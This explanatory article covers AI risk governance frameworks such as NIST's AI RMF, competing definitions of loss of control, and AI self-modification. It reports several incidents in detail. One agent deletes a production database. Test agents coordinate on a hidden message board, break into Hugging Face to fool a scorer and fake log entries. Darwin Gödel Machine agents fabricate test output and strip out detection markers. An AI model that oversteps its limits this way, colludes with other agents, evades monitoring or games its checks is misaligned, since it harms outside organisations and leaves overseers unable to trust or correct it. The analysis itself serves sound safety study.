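# AI security risk governance frameworks and human control over AI development

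## What an AI security risk governance framework is

An AI security risk governance framework is a document in which a government, a standards body or a company sets out which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) to look for, how to grade them, what safeguards each grade requires and who is responsible for them. People who build or buy an AI system can use a framework to decide whether to go ahead by a procedure they set beforehand, and to leave a written record that others can check.

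Most AI security risk governance frameworks have the same parts. Someone identifies a danger, estimates its likelihood and severity, and compares the estimate with a limit. They then apply safeguards, check what risk remains, put a named person in charge and report what goes wrong.

A clear example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards. In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to write the framework. Its use is voluntary, and NIST meant it for organisations of any size in any sector, including banks that score loans and companies that train chatbots. The framework divides the work into four functions: *govern* covers policies and responsibilities, *map* covers the context and possible impacts, *measure* covers testing, and *manage* covers decisions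 and responses. NIST is now revising version 1.0, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page.

### Models, weights and agents

A trained AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on enormous amounts of text or other data, scores the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. No programmer writes the weights, and nobody can yet tell everything a model will do by examining them, so developers find out what it can do largely by testing it.

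Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet, so it can watch for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, and cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

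An AI model does nothing until someone builds it into a system. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes models from systems and gives ChatGPT as an example of a system, since it combines a language model with a content filter. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* contrasts an AI assistant that drafts an email for a person to review and send with an agent that manages a calendar, accepting invitations and moving meetings while its owner is offline. A model that is fairly harmless in a chat window can be a serious hazard when it has access to a terminal and a set of passwords.

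Developers often use a new model inside the company well before any public release, a practice known as internal deployment. The model may write code or run experiments, sometimes without the safeguards that customers will later get. On 16 October 2026, US agencies published ten voluntary practices for AI incidents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reported that the guidance is meant above all for agents that have not yet been released to the public and run with reduced safeguards. To cover such systems in time, a framework has to apply before release.

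### One coding agent, step by step

Suppose a software company has built a coding agent and plans to give it to its own engineers first and to customers some months later. The company works through NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists the outcomes to aim for.

The staff start by asking what could go wrong. Gipiškis and colleagues distinguish harm, which is damage or loss to people, property or the environment, from a risk source, which is anything that can give rise to harm. For example, an agent's standing permission to run delete commands is a risk source that can lead to a harm such as the loss of a customer database. In May 2026, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted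 an entire production database along with its backups. The chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run such commands without user confirmation. Checklists of known risk sources help the staff find these sources, though Gipiškis and colleagues warn that no list is complete.

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, so each entry on the list needs two estimates. Suppose testers find that the agent wrongly deletes live data once in 10,000 tasks. At 2,000 tasks a day, the company should expect one deletion every five days. A deletion would cause an hour's outage if someone restored a copy, but it could end the business if no copy survived. NIST cautions that laboratory measurements may differ from what happens in real use, and that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high or low. The gravest dangers are especially hard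 to measure. Nobody has a long-run frequency for agents copying their own weights to an outside server, for example, which is one reason AI companies tend to grade such dangers by what a model can do.

The company then sets a limit on the risk it will accept. NIST calls this risk tolerance, the readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve an objective, and leaves each organisation to set its own. This company might accept at most one unrecoverable loss in ten years. Gipiškis and colleagues consider judging what is acceptable arguably the hardest step, because it mixes technical with moral judgement. In a mature industry, an engineer can look up the threshold in a standard that legislators have approved, but no such standard exists for general-purpose AI. They argue, in the context of the EU's AI Act, that neither the safety team nor its managers should decide alone what society as a whole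 would accept. NIST's framework is weak at this step, at least for catastrophic dangers, because a company can choose a high limit and then honestly pass every later step.

NIST lists four ways to respond to a risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. The company mitigates the risk with two safeguards. It makes an engineer confirm every delete command, and it moves the backups to a separate account. If the engineers catch 19 of every 20 wrong deletions, one gets through every 100 days. If one restoration in 100 fails, the company permanently loses data about once every 27 years, which is within its limit.

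That last figure is the residual risk, which is the risk left after treatment. NIST asks the company to show that this risk stays within the tolerance and to document it for customers and users. But the multiplication is only valid if the two safeguards fail independently. An agent that treats the confirmation prompt as an obstacle to get around, and finds a password for the backup account, can defeat both at once. At PocketOS, the backups were lost along with the database. The staff therefore have to look for causes that could disable several safeguards together before deciding whether to proceed. NIST says that where the risk is unacceptable, such as when catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage it.

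None of this has much force unless someone is accountable for it. NIST calls for documented roles, executives who take responsibility for decisions, and staff who are assigned and equipped to shut down a system that strays from its intended use. A National Law Review article on self-improving AI proposes financial regulation as a model. Broker-dealers must name the people who supervise their automated systems, and a firm cannot avoid liability for a malfunctioning trading algorithm by blaming the software.

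The company must also report what goes wrong after launch. The October practices, which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, are more specific about this than the 2023 framework and introduce the term "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the term means significant uninstructed actions by one or more agents that compromise the limits an operator has set or the means of human oversight. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one. After a control incident, the company would shut the agent down, preserve its logs and weights as evidence, and notify the owners of any system the agent had compromised. Before restarting the agent, the company would check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident,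 for example by replaying what the agent did.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

The coding agent can do damage without an attacker, as when it deletes a database while trying to fix a login error. It can also do damage when an outsider plants an instruction in a file it will read, which is called prompt injection. English-speaking engineers call the first a safety problem, meaning harm from a system's own faults, and the second a security problem, meaning harm from attackers. NIST also treats safety and security as separate qualities. It defines a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions, and a secure system as one that protects its data and functions against unauthorised access and use.

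An AI agent's actions can be a cybersecurity incident from one perspective and a control incident from another. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident, as the National Law Review notes, the AI system is the source. The October practices count an action as a control incident only if nobody instructed the agent to take it, which excludes actions that result from prompt injection. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests in July 2026 in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unauthorised actions in the real world. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer, who refused, to accept it. To the maintainer this was an ordinary attack, but no attacker had ordered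 it. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the count is not a failure rate for ordinary products.

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so Chinese documents on AI *anquan*, including the national framework, may use either word in their English titles. A reader who takes "security" to mean only protection from hackers will miss much of what these documents cover.

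### The pairing of self-improvement and self-replication

None of the outcomes in NIST's Core mentions an AI system that builds its successor or copies itself. Fears about such systems have a separate history. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could then design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would need to invent nothing further, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good supported building such a machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early.

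Good's short argument depends heavily on its definition, which assumes a machine that already surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. He doesn't say how fast the improvements would come or why each should be as large as the one before. Good said only that the machine could make these improvements, while the account usual today adds a motive. As Salib (2026) summarizes that account in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, an AI that gained the ability to improve itself would do so, because better capabilities are useful for almost any goal, and the rounds of improvement would continue until nobody could control the outcome. Salib disputes that motive. Good (1962) had already remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

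The well-known *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover AI systems that copy themselves as well as those that improve themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, developed these 23 principles around a conference at Asilomar in California. Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems designed to "recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity".

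The coding agent shows why the two belong together. If the agent rewrites itself after the tests, the results describe a system that no longer exists. If it has set up copies elsewhere, the person with authority to switch it off can switch off only one of them. Read literally, Principle 22 covers only systems *designed* to do these things, not a system that picks up the ability as a by-product of training. It also forbids nothing and doesn't specify the measures.

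### Control of a system and control of development

"Human control" can mean that people are able to direct, correct and shut down a system while it runs, or that people decide which systems get built, how fast, and whether to stop. The Asilomar principles cover both. Principle 16, that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, is about systems in use. The race to build them is the subject of Principle 5, under which development teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

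A society may keep control of individual AI systems but lose control of AI development, or the reverse. For example, every company might be able to switch off every agent it runs, but none will stop building stronger ones because its rivals would continue. A single company can also lose control of its own development. The National Law Review article points out that under recursive self-improvement, the current system may make the most consequential decisions about the next one, even while staff can still switch it off. Conversely, a government might halt all new training while a copy of a system that escaped earlier keeps running on rented servers.

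Good wrote about controlling both running systems and development. His condition that the machine be docile concerns a system already running. On development, he had thought it desirable in 1962 that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement also concerns development, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. NIST's framework covers development only within one organisation's authority. An organisation's executives can decide that their own coding agent should not proceed, but another company may still release a similar one.

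## What it means to lose control of an AI system

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer reliably direct it, correct it or shut it down in time to prevent serious harm. Most writers would accept a definition like this, but they disagree about whether the loss has to be permanent, how much harm has to follow, and whether the system has to be working against the people in charge of it.

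Other industries' uses of the term "loss of control" offer little help in defining it for AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation Apollo Research, reports that aviation authorities use the term for an aircraft's departure from its flight path. In the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. Stix and colleagues worry that without an agreed meaning, people will raise false alarms over minor AI failures and miss the early signs of major ones.

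### Permanent loss and lesser degrees

The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives one of the strictest definitions of loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) quotes the 2025 edition, in which general-purpose AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control" and there is no clear path to regaining it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) cites the 2026 edition as an example of work that reserves the term for a permanent loss of human oversight.

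The International AI Safety Report also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, an AI system undermines human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. In the passive kind, people stop overseeing the system in any meaningful way. The definition covers both sudden and gradual loss of control, but it excludes any loss that people recover from. For example, it would exclude a case in which agents disabled a country's hospitals for a week before engineers stopped them.

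The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more broadly. As Barrett and colleagues quote it, the risk is of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the loss need not be permanent. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 is broader still. One of the loss-of-control scenarios it lists is an AI system operating beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. Read literally, that includes the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

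Stix and colleagues try to cover both ends of this range with three degrees of loss of control. A *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They classify events by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). An event is no longer a Deviation once its economic damage reaches the threshold US agencies use for national-level events.

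This scale lets an official describe a small loss of control without predicting a global catastrophe. But Stix and colleagues used economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence when they plotted their 12 example scenarios, so the plot can't easily show a scenario that is high on one and low on the other. A system that nobody can remove but that has done little damage so far would score low on both, although it might be the more worrying case. They also leave out the gradual disempowerment of humanity, because they consider it too uncertain for their method.

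### Warning signs, time limits and motives

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of approaching threats. They wrote the paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the unwanted results. Because they expect this state to develop gradually, they watch for seven indicators:

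- scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goals that work in training but misfire in new situations
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

The six warning levels are based on what has been observed. At Level 0 nobody has observed any indicator, and at Level 1 indicators have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in systems people use, or several research findings of the same indicator, and Level 3 means a consistent pattern across different deployments. The signs of Level 4 are widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 the means of control have broken down, corrective measures do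 not work, and there is large-scale harm with few ways to contain it.

Carlucci and colleagues consider only AI agents that a developer uses inside the company. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment in time to prevent serious harm to the organisation or to society. Ordinary bugs and security failures matter only if they contribute to that state. The time limit makes this definition demanding, because a company with a working off switch can still lose control if its staff learn of the problem too late to prevent such harm.

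They also examined the safety documents that developers publish, and found a named person or body with authority to widen a model's deployment but none with authority to narrow it. They acknowledge that such a role may exist inside the companies, but outsiders can't check. Their definition covers only the developer's organisation, so it doesn't apply to an AI product in a bank or a hospital.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, return to the stricter standard, on which regaining control is very difficult or impossible. Nobody can safely wait to observe that, so they measure how close a model comes to the conditions for it. Drawing on theories of crime, they argue that three conditions have to occur together: a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They score models on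 13 aspects of these conditions, using 29 tests, and multiply the results:

*loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion*

Because the scores are multiplied, a low score for any one condition makes the total low. Suppose a model scores 0.5 for motive and 0.9 for capability. The total is 0.36 if it scores 0.8 for evasion, but 0.045 if it scores 0.1.

Across 13 models, the score correlated at 0.84 with how often each model failed in a separate set of 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the agent both achieved the harmful objective and got past the monitor. For individual pairings of a model with a scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57. These results are encouraging for tests that need fairly few resources, but the same team designed both the tests and the simulations, and the monitor was GPT-4.1, an older model that read each transcript only after the agent had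 finished. Nobody yet knows whether the score predicts failures outside the laboratory. It also doesn't measure passive loss of control, because a system with no misaligned motive scores zero however little its users understand it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In June 2026, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) stated that nobody had yet confirmed a real-world loss of control. The following month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

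The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with its technical report, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

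The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access.

There had been signs of trouble for two months. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in an internal software store, asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and added their own, and the store became an improvised message board. By late May an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, and on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped.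 The agents' heavy traffic crashed the store on 4 July. Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The rebuild incidentally erased the messages, and testing resumed on 7 July.

Agents had a new board running by the next day. Wijk and colleagues found that within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

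On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them for the others. Agents were reading confidential files on Hugging Face's servers by the following morning and running their own commands there by the afternoon. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of 533 agents that were already established on the board when it began.

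Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face therefore noticed first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Meanwhile, other agents broke further into OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. An OpenAI security alert detected that activity on 19 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection the next day, when its staff asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials they had found and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI publicly disclosed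 the incident on 21 July.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to concern ExploitGym and a similar test. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

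### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces while working out what to do. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer they expected to check their work. Early coverage, such as that of Fortune (2026), had described the agents as looking for answers to the test. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Within hours they worked out how to generate the secret codes that serve as proof of success, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got the codes.

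No such check existed in OpenAI's version of the test. The agents could have passed simply by submitting the codes they already had.

OpenAI still gives more weight to the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. But it also reports that most of the agents already had the right code, which fits METR's explanation better. The two accounts agree about impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

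Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and carried on. A few refused to take part. At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts the investigators examined showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% faked some entries, though only in small trials. The agents that explained themselves were always trying to deceive the scorer and never the staff.

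These conclusions about motive come from a limited investigation. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit. The agreed questions did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Which definitions count the incident

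The attack on Hugging Face was clearly a "control incident" as the October practices use the term, since nobody told the agents to carry it out and they broke through the limits OpenAI had set. Whether it was also a loss of control depends on the definition.

| Definition | Does the incident count? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | No | People regained control |
| EU code of practice | Arguably | OpenAI could stop the agents but for days did not know it needed to |
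| Stix and colleagues | Probably only as a Deviation | The known damage falls well short of a national event |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | No, but it is a serious warning | OpenAI could still contain the agents once it knew |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Yes | Nobody reliably halted the agents in time |
| Huang and colleagues | No | People regained control, and evasion of monitoring was largely untested |

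The case is hard to assign to a single warning level. It shows three of the four signs of Level 4: several indicators at once, attempts at concealment, and measurable harm. But it began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sort incidents by whether they occur in research or in real use, and this test became a real attack on another company.

Evasion is the difficult part of Huang and colleagues' account. The agents got around network controls, but they had no monitor of their reasoning to evade because OpenAI was not running its usual ones on these tests. OpenAI later ran its current monitors over the records and found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. On that evidence, a model can do serious damage without its developer's knowledge and still score low for evasion because nobody is monitoring it.

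The definition from Carlucci and colleagues fits the facts best, because staff could halt the agents on a given day, but not reliably or in time. On 5 July, staff shut down the software store and removed the agents' access. The agents were back on a new message board three days later, and OpenAI did not detect their next intrusion until 19 July. This definition is also the most useful for a developer, because it directs attention to how long staff take to notice a problem and who can act on it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the rate of the board's first three hours, agents would post about 200 messages in that time.

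OpenAI itself stops short of calling the episode a loss of control. It describes a "warning shot" showing that such incidents are now possible.

### When the boundary was already open

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the evaluations were misconfigured, and one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

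OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier more than once. At Anthropic, a mistake in setting up the tests was part of the cause. The UK AI Security Institute, whose test agents also took unauthorised actions that July, had opened the internet connection on purpose. The harm to an outside victim might be the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Stronger isolation would address OpenAI's problem, and better checks before a test begins would address Anthropic's. Neither would help when an agent needs internet access to do its job. People then have to rely on how the agent behaves and how closely they watch it.

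Like OpenAI's breaches, Anthropic's do not count as a loss of control by the International AI Safety Report's standard, as long as people could still stop the models. Under Carlucci and colleagues' definition, the important question is how long the breaches went unnoticed, since the disclosure came more than three months after some of the tests.

### Approving what nobody can check

People can lose control of an AI system passively, without anyone breaking into it. Suppose an official at a benefits office has to approve 200 recommendations from an AI system in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. She can't reconstruct the reasons behind them, and the system has usually been right. After a few months she approves nearly everything, even though she still has the authority to reject any recommendation and the system has never disobeyed her.

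Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists in AI, security and intelligence, describe the same pattern, in which operators review agents' output less critically as the agents prove useful, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. Detecting this requires monitoring the operators as well as the system, for example by measuring how often they still reject a recommendation.

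The METR inquiry is a small, real example. The investigators had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and Wijk and colleagues admit that they had to defer to it to a substantial extent. The investigators caught several errors, including a summary that did not make clear that one agent's action was malicious and deceptive, but they could not rule out that the model had misled them. Unlike the benefits official, they knew how much they were taking on trust and said so. They also judged that they could not have completed the inquiry in that time without AI.

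Kulveit and colleagues extend this concern to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments have served human interests partly because they depended on human participation. Employers needed workers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers, which gave ordinary people bargaining power even where their formal rights were weak. If AI takes over that work, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to respond to what people want. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or deceiving anyone. Each step can be sensible in itself, as when a firm automates a department because its competitors have done so.

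Keeping their votes, their property and the legal right to switch AI systems off may not be enough for people to reverse course if they dislike the result, once society relies on those systems. A government that can't collect taxes, run hospitals or defend itself without AI has the legal power to turn it off but could hardly do so, because it would lose those functions. Voters who depend on AI systems for their information may also not notice that anything has gone wrong.

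## AI systems that change their own code or build their successors

"Self-modification" can refer to four different activities. An AI agent may edit its own settings or tools, rewrite the program that surrounds its model, or retrain the model's weights. It may also do the research that produces an improved successor, which leaves the original model unchanged. These activities differ greatly in how well they are documented and how easily a developer can inspect and undo them.

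### Four kinds of self-modification

The coding agent described earlier might keep a file of standing instructions. After failing a task, it could add an instruction to run the tests before submitting its work, or write a small search tool for later use. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 system that works this way, Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools while repairing software faults. A developer can read the edited files and restore the earlier versions.

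A model needs a program around it, often called a scaffold, which controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. An agent that can edit code can edit its own scaffold, and it may then perform much better with the same weights. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest example. A scaffold is ordinary code, so a developer can compare two versions line by line and restore the old one. But Zhang and colleagues warn that many rounds of rewriting could produce a program too complicated for people to understand.

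Retraining is harder to inspect, because a developer can't read the new weights to find out what changed and has to test the model again from the beginning. A developer who keeps the old weights can still go back to them. By 2017, narrow systems had reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by training on games against themselves, but people had written the training procedure and the rules of the game determined who had won. A general-purpose agent that decides how to retrain its own model would have neither a procedure written by people nor fixed rules for judging the result. Zhang and colleagues left that step to future work because training large models takes so much computing.

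AI agents already do part of the research on their successors, as the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI below show. Staff can read any single change an agent makes to the company's code, but perhaps not every change. They can also refuse to train or release the next model. Undoing the agents' work is harder, because their code, tests and training data may already be in use throughout the company.

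| Activity | Evidence so far | Can a developer inspect the change? | Can a developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing settings or tools | Shown in working agents | Yes, by reading the files | Yes |
| Rewriting the program around a fixed model | Shown in research systems | Yes, while the code stays readable | Yes, from saved versions |
| Retraining its own weights | Shown in narrow cases such as board games | Only by testing the new model | Yes, from saved weights |
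| Researching the next model | Partly shown, with people setting the direction | Only in part, because there is so much of it | Only in part |

The answers about reversal assume that the developer controls every copy of the system.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the rewrite would help. The idea stayed theoretical because such proofs are practically impossible for real software. For example, an extra testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its model was trained. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with trial and error.

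They began with one simple agent. It consisted of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model's weights never changed. Each round then went as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have produced few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks and proposes one new feature.
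3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which creates a child agent.
4. The system tests the child on 10 tasks. If the child can still edit code, it faces 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a set of 200.
5. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system discards the rest.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real faults in open-source software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were ones a good engineer might have made, such as letting the agent replace a particular piece of text instead of rewriting a whole file, or having it attempt a task several times and use a model to choose the best attempt.

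Zhang and colleagues also ran two stripped-down versions to find out where the gains came from. In one, the original agent made all the modifications and never improved itself, and progress soon tapered off. The other had no archive and always built on the latest agent, so a bad change made later improvements harder. The archive mattered because progress was uneven. In the line of agents that led to the best one, an agent twice scored lower than its parent before scores rose again.

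The improved scaffold also worked with a model it was not developed with. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. Improvements carried over less reliably between tests. The best agent from the Polyglot run solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, only slightly more than the starting agent's 20.0%.

These results show that an agent can usefully rewrite its own scaffold, but they are weaker evidence of runaway self-improvement. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that an agent that gets better at coding tests gets better at improving itself, and didn't measure its ability to improve itself directly. There is also a limit to how much a better scaffold can help an agent whose model is fixed.

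Some of the agents wrote text that looked like the output of a testing tool they had never run, then continued as if their code had passed. Zhang and colleagues gave the system the new goal of reducing these fabrications, which they detected with special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been told not to. The researchers could trace this because it was a readable change in the agent's code. If the same behavior had arisen through retraining, they would have had no such code change to find.

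Later systems have loosened some of the restrictions. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2026) judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, because an agent that programs well may have descendants that perform poorly. In Zhang and colleagues' system, people wrote the procedure that governs self-modification. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a later system, Hyperagents (2026), can edit that procedure too, and that the system's gains extend across several domains. A developer who wants to check such a system has to examine how it chooses its changes as well as the changes themselves.

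### How much AI research AI now does

The largest claims about self-improvement concern AI systems that build their successors, and most of the evidence comes from the companies that develop AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

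In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

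Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster.

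In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that the supervision recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

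The ability to choose the next research step is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. In 64% of cases, a separate Claude that could see how the session had turned out judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The 64% therefore measures how often the model avoids a known mistake, and doesn't show that it has better judgement than the researcher overall.

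Anthropic says Claude's judgement still has large gaps when it has to choose goals, in both engineering and research. People are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. A system that carries out set tasks very well but can't make those decisions is still far from being able to build a successor alone.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead compares how long agents run with how long people work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. The measure ignores results, so an agent that fails for eight hours adds as much to it as one that succeeds. OpenAI also says that it now has an automated "research intern",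 a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

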